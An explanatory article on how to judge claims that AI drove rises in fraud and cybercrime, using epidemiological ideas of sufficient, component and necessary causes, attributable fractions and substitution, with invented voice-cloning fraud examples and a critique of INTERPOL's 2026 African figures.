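# Claims that AI caused a rise in crime, fraud or attacks: how to judge them

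## What it means to say that AI caused a rise in a harm

Police forces, security companies and newspapers often say that artificial intelligence (AI) has driven a rise in fraud, cyberattacks or abuse, but they usually don't specify what kind of effect they mean. On 3 August 2026, for instance, INTERPOL (2026), the organisation through which national police forces cooperate, announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". It added that cybercrime losses there had risen from USD 192 million in 2024 to USD 484 million, "driven primarily by" AI-facilitated scams, the harvesting of passwords and automated social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access).

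The wording shifts from one place to the next. The headline of the announcement has AI "linked to" more than half of cybercrime. In JURIST's *INTERPOL report finds AI linked to over half of cybercrime in Africa* (2026), a legal news service's account of it, AI "now drives" that share. The full study, INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), contains the weakest version, that 55 per cent of cases "involved AI in some capacity" according to a survey that 36 countries answered, and a few lines earlier the strongest, that AI has become "the core operational driver of cybercrime". A reader could take all this in at least four ways:

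- AI was present in many of the cases.
- Offenders could not have carried out those cases without AI.
- The total was higher than it would have been without AI.
- AI explains most of the increase since the earlier year.

AI can be used in most frauds and still cause only a small part of a rise in fraud, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country records 1,000 payment frauds in one year and 1,500 in the next, and that offenders used a cloned voice in 800 of the 1,500, or 53 per cent. Suppose also that 500 of those 800 victims would have lost the same money to an ordinary forged email. That leaves 300 frauds that depended on AI. If the offenders behind 200 of those 300 would otherwise have committed 200 other frauds, the country would have had 1,400 frauds without AI. AI therefore added 100 frauds, one fifth of the rise of 500. A journalist who knew only that fraud rose by half and that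 53 per cent of cases involved AI could easily write that AI drove the surge.

People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook AI's contribution. Victims can't tell when offenders have used a chatbot to translate scripts or sort stolen data, so AI can add to the number of frauds without anyone recording its use.

### The parts of one fraud

Epidemiologists have worked on this sort of problem for decades, because they had to explain how smoking can cause lung cancer when many smokers never get it. Their terms apply fairly well to crime, and one invented case is enough to introduce them.

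A fraudster phones an accounts clerk at a building firm, using a clone of the finance director's voice. The caller quotes a real invoice number from leaked company files and asks the clerk to send USD 40,000 to a supplier's "new" account. The firm's rules let the clerk pay without ringing the director back on a known number. The bank's instant-payment system moves the money in seconds, and by the afternoon it has left the country.

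The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the AI tools in question, all else equal. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, trace this idea of causation to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". In the building firm's case, the counterfactual removes only the voice-cloning software. The leaked files, the bank and the lax rule are still there, and so is the fraudster, who could try something else.

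A sufficient cause is a complete combination of conditions that produces the harm whenever it is present. Here the combination is the cloned voice, the leaked invoice number, the instant payment, the missing call-back rule, and ordinary conditions such as the clerk being at work that day. The voice alone would not have been enough. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use the example of a light switch. People think of the switch as the cause of the light because it moves last, but the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb. The cloned voice is like the switch because it is the newest part of the fraud and the closest to the payment, and newspapers will lead with it.

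Each of the four conditions is a contributory cause (epidemiologists say "component cause"), meaning one part of a combination that produces the harm. Other combinations could have led to the same loss, such as a forged email and a tired clerk, or a dishonest employee with access to the accounts. Pearce and Vandenbroucke connect this model with the philosopher John Mackie's account, in which a typical cause is not sufficient by itself but is a needed part of a combination that is sufficient, though not necessary, for the effect. The cloned voice is a cause in this sense.

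A necessary cause is a condition without which the harm, or a given case of it, would not have happened. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, a review of causal models, uses tuberculosis to illustrate a harm that has a necessary cause. Nobody develops the disease without the bacterium, though the bacterium alone is not enough. AI is not necessary for payment fraud in general, since people impersonated finance directors long before anyone could clone a voice. But Rothman and Greenland point out that a contributing cause that is neither necessary nor sufficient in general is still necessary for some of the cases that occur, so blocking it would prevent those cases.

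A police report may well lack the facts needed to tell whether AI voice cloning caused the building firm's loss of USD 40,000. If the clerk habitually ignores payment requests by email and would have recognised a stranger's voice, the clone was necessary to the loss. If the fraudster had a forged email ready and the clerk would have paid the same amount on it, the case is one of substitution, the use of AI for an offence that the offender would have committed anyway with another tool. The marginal increase is the harm that exists with AI minus the harm that would have existed without it, which is USD 40,000 in the first case and zero in the second. If the email would have persuaded the clerk to pay only USD 25,000, the marginal increase is USD 15,000.

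Rothman and Greenland count something as a cause if, without it, the event would not have occurred or would have occurred later. Suppose the cloned voice got the money on Tuesday and the email would have got it on Friday. The clone caused Tuesday's loss, but it added nothing to the year's losses unless the fraudster used the three days to defraud another firm, which is why a fraudster would want a faster tool.

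### Why one loss happened and why losses rose

A detective on the building firm's case wants to know why this loss happened, while a finance minister wants to know what the year's losses would have been without voice cloning. A good answer to the detective's question may be of little use to the minister. *Unraveling Causality*, a 2025 review of epidemiological methods, makes the same distinction between the sufficient-cause model, which addresses "why does it happen?", and the counterfactual model, which addresses "what if?".

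The leaked files helped to cause the loss, but if stolen company data was just as easy to buy a year earlier, leaks do not explain why there is more fraud now. A rise has to be explained by something that changed, though that may be the conditions that an existing cause depends on. Rothman and Greenland stress that the strength of a cause depends on how common its complementary conditions are, so it can shift over time while the mechanism stays the same. For example, fraudsters might use the same voice software to the same extent two years running, while the country's banks move from next-day to instant payments in between. Transfers that a bank would have stopped overnight would then go through, and losses to cloned voices would rise with no change in AI. Most people would reasonably blame instant payments for the rise, but it would also have been smaller without the voice software. The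 two contributions overlap, so the percentages that analysts assign to each need not add up to 100.

A condition that is present everywhere can explain none of the variation in a harm, even when changing that condition would prevent the harm. Pearce and Vandenbroucke's example is phenylketonuria, a disorder that causes intellectual disability in people who have certain genes and eat a diet high in phenylalanine, a common component of protein. Nearly everyone eats such a diet, so genes explain almost all the difference between people who fall ill and people who don't, and diet explains almost none. Yet doctors prevent the disease by changing the diet. Missing call-back rules may well be similar. If most firms have never had a call-back rule, the lack of one explains none of the recent increase in payment fraud, but introducing one could still prevent much of it.

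The word "driven" tends to hide all this. INTERPOL (2026) said in June that cybercrime in Asia and the South Pacific was increasing dramatically, "driven by" rapid digitalization, new technologies and better organised criminal networks. All three probably contributed, but this description doesn't indicate how much each did.

The African announcement also confuses a level with a change. The 55 per cent is a level, describing how widespread AI was in 2025, while the doubling of losses is a change. A high level of AI use is compatible with a rise that AI caused, a rise that something else caused, or no rise at all. INTERPOL describes the 55 per cent as a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure. Even with one, the two shares would not establish that the growth in AI use caused the growth in losses.

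The loss figures match the totals for two police operations, and such totals depend heavily on which gangs the investigators went after and for how long. The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025) lists USD 192,976,558 and 35,224 victims for Operation Serengeti in 2024, and USD 484,965,199 and 87,858 victims for Operation Serengeti 2.0 in 2025. The first operation ran for two months, according to INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024), and the second ran from June to August. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) presented the same totals as the "total value of cybercrime", and INTERPOL's 2026 assessment cites a Microsoft publication for them.

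One case accounts for most of the second total. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports that police in Zambia broke up a cryptocurrency investment scheme with 65,000 victims and an estimated USD 300 million in losses. Without it, the 2025 operation comes to roughly USD 185 million and 23,000 victims, both lower than the year before. The average loss per victim was about USD 5,500 in both operations. The scheme relied on large advertising campaigns that promised high returns, and INTERPOL's account does not mention AI. The organisers may have used AI in the advertisements, and INTERPOL may hold files that establish this, but the published numbers do not show that the rise was "driven primarily by" AI-facilitated scams.

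### Attempts, successes and losses

"Fraud rose" can refer to more attempts, more successful attempts or more money lost, and one can rise without the others. Suppose the fraudster with the cloned voice rings 50 firms, 49 of them call the director back, and one pays USD 40,000. A year later, better software lets the same person ring 500 firms, of which 499 call back and one pays USD 40,000. A police force that counts reported calls would record a tenfold increase, while an insurer that counts claims would record no change.

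Real figures for attempts, successful attacks and losses also differ sharply. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier by email to redirect a payment, made up 2 per cent of the threats that Microsoft observed but 21 per cent of successful attacks. A ranking by attempts would put it near the bottom. INTERPOL's 2026 assessment describes a Senegal-based attempt to divert USD 7.9 million from a petroleum company, in which the authorities froze the destination account in time. The case belongs in a count of attempts, but including the sum would inflate a total of losses. Loss figures also vary with the definition used. The assessment gives both the USD 484 million figure and an estimate of at least USD 5 billion in direct damage across Africa in the same year.

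Some counts measure none of these. INTERPOL's assessment reports that "SIM swap" fraud, in which a criminal gets a victim's phone number moved to a new SIM card, rose by 327 per cent in Kenya. But the headline of the news story it cites gives 327 per cent as the increase in *investigations* at the phone company Safaricom. Investigations can increase because fraud did, or because the company looked harder for it.

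### AI compared with what?

How much AI added to the building firm's loss depends on what it is compared with, so a number for "the effect of AI" has no meaning until the alternative is named. Compared with a call in the fraudster's own voice, which the clerk would not have believed, AI added the full USD 40,000. Compared with the forged email, it added USD 15,000 on the figures above, and compared with last year's voice software, perhaps a few hundred dollars. Compared with a talented human mimic, it may have added nothing to the loss and only made the fraud more convenient.

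*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models several kinds of cyberattack. Its baseline is the level of risk if attackers get no significant use or benefit from AI, and its marginal risk is the additional risk if every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. The actual situation in any given year lies somewhere between these two extremes, so the result is not an estimate of how much risk AI has added so far.

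Public claims are usually vaguer. A picture caption in *How AI Is fuelling global cyber fraud*, a World Economic Forum article by Goldstein and Moschetta, reads "Thanks to AI, cyber fraud is on the rise". The article cites an INTERPOL figure that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as "traditional" methods. Microsoft uses the same multiple for the rate at which people click on AI-enhanced phishing messages. Neither figure is a count of frauds, and neither source estimates how much fraud there would have been without AI. Widespread use of AI by criminals does not show that it caused a rise either. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) notes that criminals increasingly use AI, but reports that the information from text models gave would-be offenders "relatively minimal uplift", or extra help.

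Wrongly blaming AI for a rise in harm costs money, and so does wrongly ruling it out. In December 2024 Namibia's national telecoms provider lost 500,000 customer records, and INTERPOL's assessment attributes the breach to an administrative portal left open to the internet. A government that thinks of cybercrime as an AI problem may buy deepfake detectors and leave such portals open. In Tanzania, attempts at mobile-money fraud fell by 19 per cent after the authorities enforced stricter SIM registration. That measure has nothing to do with AI, though the claim that it caused the fall needs the same scrutiny as claims about AI. People who have learned to listen for a robotic voice may still trust a forged email, whereas the habit of calling back protects them against both fake calls and fake emails.

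Dismissing AI's role would be just as careless. In Uganda, a deepfake video of a prominent figure promoted a fraudulent investment, and victims lost more than USD 2 million before the authorities stepped in. According to INTERPOL, only 22 per cent of digital forensic units in the countries it surveyed have a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Investigators without that knowledge will record some AI-enabled frauds as ordinary fraud. A clerk who has heard that voice cloning is mostly hype also has less reason to call the director back to check that a request is real.

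## How much of a harm one contributing cause can answer for

The building firm lost USD 40,000 because several conditions came together, so it makes little sense to ask which of them "really" caused the loss. Epidemiologists describe the combinations of conditions, then work out how many cases would disappear if one condition were removed. Kenneth Rothman gave them a model for this in 1976. His definition of a cause, which Pearce and Vandenbroucke quote, covers anything that "initiates or permits" a sequence of events ending in the effect, alone or together with other causes. By this definition, a missing call-back rule, which only permits a fraud, is as much a cause as the phone call.

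Epidemiologists usually draw the model as a set of pies. Each pie is one sufficient cause, and each slice is one component cause. A pie produces the harm once all its slices are present, and not before. Most harms have several pies, and the same slice can belong to more than one. At the building firm, a fraud by forged email would have needed the same leaked invoice number and missing call-back rule as the fraud by cloned voice. Slices can also arrive years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe a head injury that damages someone's balance and, years later, contributes to a fall on an icy path. Company files that leaked in 2023 can likewise contribute to a fraud in 2026.

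The model is of limited use for measurement. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes it as more important for concepts than for inference, because several different mechanisms can produce the same counterfactual effect. An analyst who knows only that 100 firms lost money has to look into the cases to find out which pies caused the losses.

### The short circuit and the fire

A decade before the pies, John Mackie set out their philosophical counterpart in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). His example is a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. It was not sufficient either, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie calls such a cause "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient",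 or an INUS condition for short. In symbols, the fire happens if and only if (A and X) or Y, where A is the short circuit, X is the other conditions it needs, and Y is any other combination that would start a fire.

On Mackie's account, someone who says that A caused the fire is usually making four claims: A belongs to some sufficient combination, A was present, the other parts of that combination were present, and no sufficient combination without A was present. A police record marked "AI involved" supports the second claim, that AI was present. It seldom shows whether the clerk was already about to pay in response to a forged email from the same fraudster, so it falls well short of showing that AI caused the fraud in this sense.

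The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* sets out the objection that INUS conditions require some combination of conditions that the effect always follows. If the clerk's decision is partly a matter of chance, no such combination exists. Most of the measures below avoid this problem by comparing risks across many people.

### Why the same software can look strong or weak

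A cause looks stronger when the other conditions it needs are more common. In an invented example, 1 firm in 100 loses money each year to frauds that need no AI, and cloned-voice calls succeed only at firms with leaked invoices and no call-back rule. If another 5 firms in 100 meet both conditions and fraudsters call every firm, the share of firms losing money rises from 1 in 100 to 6 in 100. The risk ratio, meaning the risk with the cause divided by the risk without it, is 6. If most of the vulnerable firms then adopt a call-back rule, so that only 1 in 100 remains vulnerable, the ratio falls to 2 even though the software hasn't changed.

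The ratio can also fall because other frauds become more common. If 5 firms in 100 would lose money without AI and the calls add another 5, the ratio is again 2, although AI adds as many frauds as it did when the ratio was 6. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill reported in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) that smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. Rothman and Greenland point out that heart disease is common, so any ratio for it will be comparatively small. To count extra deaths, Hill advised using the difference between the rates, not their ratio. Payment fraud was common before AI, so a modest risk ratio could accompany a large number of additional victims.

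### From a share of cases to a share caused

The attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the cause. If firms that receive cloned calls lose money RR times as often as the same firms would have without AI, then one in every RR of their losses would have happened anyway, and the remaining share, (RR − 1)/RR, depends on AI. To get from these firms to the country as a whole, the analyst multiplies by p, the share of all cases in which the victim was exposed to the cause:

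attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1)/RR

The attributable fraction goes back to a 1953 formula by Levin, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, and now has a confusing number of names. Suppose a police force finds AI in 600 of 1,000 payment frauds, so p is 60 per cent. The number of frauds that AI added then depends entirely on the risk ratio.

| Risk ratio | Share of the AI cases that needed AI | Attributable fraction | Frauds added, out of 1,000 |
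|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 10% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 20% | 200 |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 300 |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 480 |
| 10 | 90% | 54% | 540 |

If the ratio is 1, AI appears in 600 frauds but adds none, because the same firms would have paid on a forged email. As the ratio rises, the attributable fraction can approach 60 per cent but never pass it, provided the police recognised every AI case. The fraction can also be larger when AI appears in fewer cases, if the ratio is high enough. If AI appeared in only 20 per cent of frauds but the ratio was 10, the attributable fraction would be 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a 60 per cent share at a ratio of 1.2.

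This formula is easy to misuse. One mistake is to compare firms that received calls with cloned voices to firms that nobody tried to defraud, which would give an enormous ratio. The right comparison is with what the same fraudsters would have done to the same firms without AI. Another mistake is to forget victims outside the group. If fraudsters without voice software would have spent their time robbing other firms, the formula overstates what AI added.

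The remaining mistake is to set p to the share of firms targeted instead of the share of losses in which AI was present. Suppose 20 per cent of firms receive cloned calls, the ratio is 6, and 1 per cent of firms would lose money without AI. Among 10,000 firms, the 2,000 that receive calls suffer 120 losses and the other 8,000 suffer 80. AI is therefore present in 60 per cent of the 200 losses, which gives an attributable fraction of 50 per cent. This is correct, since there would have been 100 losses without AI. Setting p to 20 per cent would give 17 per cent.

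### Why the percentages can add up to more than 100

A fraud usually has several causes, so analysts can count it once for each. The table below uses invented figures to sort 100 payment frauds by which of three conditions each one needed. It leaves out ordinary conditions, such as a clerk being at work.

| Number of frauds | Needed a cloned voice | Needed leaked invoice data | Needed a missing call-back rule |
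|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | No | No | Yes |
| 20 | No | No | No |
| Frauds that would vanish without the condition | 30 | 55 | 80 |

The attributable fractions are 30 per cent for voice cloning, 55 per cent for data leaks and 80 per cent for missing call-back rules, which add up to 165 per cent. It would be true here that AI accounts for 30 per cent of fraud, but that does not limit other causes to the remaining 70 per cent, because the frauds attributed to missing call-back rules include all the AI frauds. Adding the percentages also does not predict the combined effect of two measures. Eliminating both voice cloning and data leaks would prevent 55 frauds rather than 85, because every voice-cloning fraud also depended on a data leak.

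Rothman and Greenland use invented rates of head and neck cancer to show the same overlap. The rate is 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. For people who do both, giving up smoking would prevent 9 of the 12 cases, or 75 per cent, and giving up alcohol would prevent 8, or 67 per cent.

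They also describe a dispute in which scientists made the opposite mistake. An unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health in the 1970s proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40 per cent was left. But one cancer can have both smoking and asbestos among its causes, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. The critics' argument therefore did not show that the estimate was too high, though it may well have been. A bank would make the same error if it attributed 90 per cent of fraud to leaks and lax procedures and concluded that AI could explain at most 10 per cent.

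### Being part of a case without adding one

An attributable fraction leaves out cases in which the cause contributed but the harm would have happened anyway. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish excess cases from etiologic cases. An excess case is one that would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one in which the exposure played a part, even if it only made the case occur sooner. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but not vice versa. The attributable fraction in the formula above is the excess fraction.

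Their main example is a group of soldiers who were present at a nuclear weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25 per cent. But two different explanations fit these figures. The radiation may have caused mutations in 6 men and had no effect on the others, in which case it contributed to 25 per cent of the cases. Or it may have brought every leukaemia forward by five years, so that 6 cases that would have occurred just after the 20 years occurred within them. In that case it contributed to all 24. Studying more soldiers would not show which explanation is right, because that depends on the biology.

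With fraud, the difficulty is often the reverse. Nobody can tell from a leukaemia whether radiation contributed, but a recording of a phone call may well show that the voice was cloned. Investigators can therefore sometimes establish AI's part in individual cases, which is closer to the etiologic fraction, without a good estimate of how many firms would have lost money without AI. Answering the finance minister's question about the year's losses requires the excess fraction, which a count of AI cases won't provide.

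The gap between the two fractions grows when other ways of producing the harm are common. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, follow 100 imaginary people with a gene variant and 100 otherwise identical people without it for 12 years. Five people with the variant develop liver cancer and three without it do, a risk ratio of about 1.7. One of the five would have developed the disease later even without the variant, as that person's counterpart did through a hepatitis infection. Counting that case as caused by the variant raises the ratio to 2.5.

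In another calculation, three of the slices are each present in 40 per cent of people, and 6.4 per cent of people have two complete pies. When one of those slices rises to 60 per cent, 9.6 per cent of people do. As leaked data and ready-made phishing kits spread, a cloned voice will more often do a job that another tool could have done. AI could then be used in more and more frauds while its excess fraction hardly changes.

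The epidemiologist Charles Poole thought this idea simple enough to explain without pies, by comparing what happens to each person with and without the exposure. Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010) responded to his criticism in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*. The pies are still useful in fraud cases because they help an investigator remember to look for the second route.

### Which cause got there first

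Philosophers call this problem preemption. If the cloned voice gets the building firm's money on Tuesday, the fraudster has no need to send the email that would have got it on Friday. The clone plainly took the money, although the firm would have lost it anyway. The philosopher David Lewis published the best-known counterfactual theory of causation in 1973 and later revised it radically because of doubts about such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Mackie's INUS account handles this case better, because the clone's combination of conditions was complete and the email's was not, since nobody sent it. *Mackie Remixed (2007)* argues that the account handles preemption best of all, though it has other problems that call for a dramatic revision.

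Mackie also gives a cricketing example that suits fraud well. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman is injured, so he cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either failure alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat given the other. The injury was necessary, because it led to both. In the building firm's case, the cloned call and the email both relied on the leaked invoice number. The firm would still have lost the money without the cloned call, but not without the leak.

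Courts face the same problem. They usually apply the "but-for" test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This test fails when two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, because it clears both fire-raisers. Some US courts have therefore considered whether an act was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which is flexible but doesn't define how much is substantial. In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. Both fires pass this test, which is close to Mackie's account. Applying but-for to a whole year's losses roughly identifies the excess cases, while applying NESS identifies something closer to the etiologic cases.

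How much a defendant should pay is a separate question from how much of the harm it caused. Greenland and Robins note that American lung cancer victims who had both smoked and worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from whoever was responsible for the asbestos. A court can hold a voice-cloning company, a bank or a fraudster liable for a whole loss without deciding that the defendant was the only cause, so a verdict is poor evidence about AI's share of fraud.

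### The probability that a given case needed AI

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined one probability for looking back at a loss and another for looking ahead to one. The probability of necessity is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the harm would have occurred if the cause had been present, given that neither occurred. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), written in 2000, works out how precisely data can determine these probabilities.

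Suppose researchers ring 1,000 randomly chosen clerks with a cloned voice and send a forged email to another 1,000. Sixty pay after the call and 40 after the email, so the risks are 0.06 and 0.04. For data of this kind, free of confounding, the probability of necessity is at least

(0.06 − 0.04)/0.06 = 0.33

and the data allow it to be as high as 1. The range is wide because nobody can observe the same clerk under both conditions. The 60 who paid after the call may include 40 who would have paid on the email too, which leaves 20 who needed the call. Or the call and the email may fool entirely different people, in which case all 60 needed it. If there were no clerks who would pay on the email but resist the call, the answer would be exactly 33 per cent. Tian and Pearl call that assumption monotonicity, and it is often reasonable for a poison. It is doubtful for two tools of fraud, since some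 people distrust phone calls and others distrust emails.

For a clerk who received the email and didn't pay, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the call would have made them pay. It is between 0.02/0.96 and 0.06/0.96, or about 2 to 6 per cent. The call may have been essential to most of the losses it contributed to, yet it would fail with nearly all the clerks who resist the email. A headline may be right that one spectacular loss wouldn't have happened without AI, but readers can learn little from it about their own risk.

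The probability of necessity is the probability that a given case would not have occurred without the cause. Its lower limit is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, which is also the formula for the attributable fraction. Courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility, and Tian and Pearl explain why that rule is cautious. If there is no confounding, the probability of necessity must exceed one half when the risk ratio is above 2, and it may still exceed one half when the ratio is lower.

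Confounding can completely change the estimated share of a harm that is due to one cause. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a drug, an experiment finds 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among people who took it. But among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 per 1,000 users and 28 per 1,000 non-users died. The death rate among users was low because the incurably ill had avoided the drug. Overall, 15 per 1,000 of these patients died, compared with the 14 that the experiment predicts if nobody had taken the drug, so the drug added 1 death per 1,000 patients. Exactly 1 patient per 1,000 took the drug and died, so the drug caused every death among its users.

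If fraudsters save voice-cloned calls for firms where emails have failed, AI may have been necessary for nearly all the losses from those calls, even though an experiment on randomly chosen clerks finds only a small advantage. Fraudsters can also use an older tool or make no attempt. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect (2022)* extends the bounds on the probability of causation to cases with more than two options.

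### What Hill's viewpoints add

Often nobody has a trustworthy risk ratio for AI and a harm, only the observation that both went up. In a 1965 address on how to judge such associations, Hill listed nine things to consider: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose-response, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. He rejected hard-and-fast rules and wrote that none of the nine was indispensable, though people often treat the list as a set of criteria. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a recent review that applies the list, treats timing as indispensable, an exception that is not in Hill's text. For Hill, the fundamental question was whether any other explanation fitted the facts equally well or better.

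Timing helps test claims about AI because the tools have release dates. Voice cloning cannot explain growth in fraud that came before fraudsters could use it. It may still explain later growth, because, as Rothman and Greenland note, timing rules out causation only in the cases where the effect came before its supposed cause.

A dose-response pattern, in which harm rises with exposure, also helps support a causal claim. Hill gave weight to the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked. If AI is behind a rise in fraud, losses should grow most in the kinds of fraud, languages or countries where offenders took it up most. But a confounder can produce the same pattern. Down syndrome becomes more common with each later birth in a family, but only because the mothers are older. Countries where fraudsters use more AI may also have more instant payments, which could explain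 their larger losses.

An analyst checks coherence by asking whether the claim fits everything else known about the harm. Hill found that workers in the dusty rooms of cotton mills had over three times as much respiratory illness as their colleagues but no more illness of other kinds, as one would expect if dust was the cause. Similarly, voice cloning should increase losses from phone impersonation but not the theft of bank cards from letterboxes. If both rise equally, the cause is probably something broader, such as a recession or a new system for reporting fraud.

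Hill's other viewpoints are less useful here. The strength of an association depends on how common the other contributing causes are. Plausibility and analogy are too easy to satisfy, since almost anyone can imagine how AI would help a criminal. Consistent findings from ten security firms are weak evidence if the firms all label cases the same way, because they will make the same errors. By experiment, Hill mainly meant removing the suspected cause, which can give strong evidence but can also mislead. In Rothman and Greenland's example, someone who believes that swamp gas causes malaria drains the swamps, and malaria falls as predicted, but only because the mosquitoes have gone. Similarly, fraud might fall after police close a criminal voice-cloning service because they also arrested a gang that could have done as well with email.

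## Telling added harm from a change of tools

Analysts can rarely find out what each fraudster would have done without AI, but they can sometimes estimate what the total number of frauds would have been. Suppose a country records 1,000 frauds in one year and 1,200 in the next, and offenders used AI in 600 of the 1,200. Suppose also that fraud was already growing before the AI tools arrived, and that this trend alone would have taken the total to 1,100. The 100 frauds above the trend are the marginal increase. The other 500 AI frauds are substitution, because they replaced frauds that would have happened without AI.

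The 100 added frauds are one sixth of the AI cases, 8.3 per cent of all cases (the attributable fraction) and half of the rise. A police force could therefore truthfully say that AI was involved in 50 per cent of frauds, that it caused 8 per cent of them, or that it caused 50 per cent of the increase.

The estimate of 100 added frauds is 1,200 minus the forecast of 1,100, so the number of frauds involving AI doesn't affect it. The estimate would still be 100 if investigators had found AI in 300 frauds, or in 900. But a small error in the forecast would change the estimate a lot.

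| Frauds expected without AI | Frauds that AI added | Share of the 600 AI cases | Share of all 1,200 cases | Share of the rise of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 33% | 17% | 100% |
| 1,050 | 150 | 25% | 13% | 75% |
| 1,100 | 100 | 17% | 8% | 50% |
| 1,150 | 50 | 8% | 4% | 25% |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If an analyst's forecast is 50 frauds too low, an error of less than 5 per cent, the analyst overstates AI's contribution by half. A newspaper that attributes the whole difference between the two years to AI is using the top row, because it assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at 1,000.

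The distinction between added harm and a change of tools applies to total harm, not to individual cases. If a gang that used to email builders now phones dentists with a cloned voice and steals the same amount, some dentists have lost money because of AI, but the country's total losses haven't changed.

### When AI makes each fraud costlier

Suppose that a fraud without AI costs the victim USD 10,000 on average, and that the same fraud with AI costs USD 15,000 because the victim believes the story for longer. Without AI, the country would have lost USD 11 million to 1,100 frauds. It actually lost USD 15 million, with USD 6 million lost to frauds without AI and USD 9 million to frauds with it. AI therefore added USD 4 million. The 100 added frauds account for USD 1.5 million of that. The other USD 2.5 million comes from the 500 substituted frauds, which each cost USD 5,000 more than they would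 have with an older tool.

In this example AI caused 8 per cent of the frauds but 27 per cent of the losses. Losses rose from USD 10 million to USD 15 million, and AI caused 80 per cent of that rise. Treating the 500 substituted frauds as only a change of tools would leave out most of the losses that AI caused.

To do this calculation for a real country, an analyst has to estimate four quantities:

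- the number of frauds in which offenders used AI (A)
- the number of frauds there would have been without AI (N₀)
- the average loss in a fraud with AI (L₁)
- the average loss in the same frauds if the offenders had used another tool (L₀)

If N is the actual number of frauds, the loss that AI added is

(N − N₀) × L₁ + [A − (N − N₀)] × (L₁ − L₀)

Police records can supply imperfect figures for A and L₁, but not for N₀ or L₀, which describe what would have happened that year without AI. The average loss in frauds without AI may be too low an estimate of L₀, because offenders may save their best tools for their richest targets. If the 500 victims would have lost USD 13,000 each to a forged email, AI added USD 2.5 million, not USD 4 million.

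### What offenders do when they lose an opportunity

An analyst who wants to estimate N₀ needs some idea of what offenders would do without their tools. Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, because critics of locks, cameras and police patrols often argue that these only move crime elsewhere, an effect called displacement. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police officers, lists five types, in which offenders change the place, time, target, method or kind of crime. When new offenders take over from people the police have arrested, Guerette calls it replacement rather than displacement, because no offender has moved.

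When a fraudster switches from forged emails to cloned voices, criminologists call the change of method tactical displacement, although in this case nobody forced it. AI could also encourage other types of displacement. A burglar may take up online fraud because a chatbot makes it easy, and a gang may start targeting victims in a country whose language it could not write before. In the burglar's case, counting only frauds would overstate the harm that AI added, because the count would leave out the drop in burglaries.

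Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, treated offending as a series of choices, whereas some theories of criminality imply that displacement is inevitable because people with a criminal disposition will find an outlet for it somehow. Each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", such as the skill and effort it takes, the likely payoff and the risk of arrest or confrontation, which attract some people and put others off. Many people who would steal a card number would never rob someone in the street, even for the same money. An offender who loses one opportunity will switch only if another suits their skills and is worth the effort and risk, and otherwise may offend less or stop.

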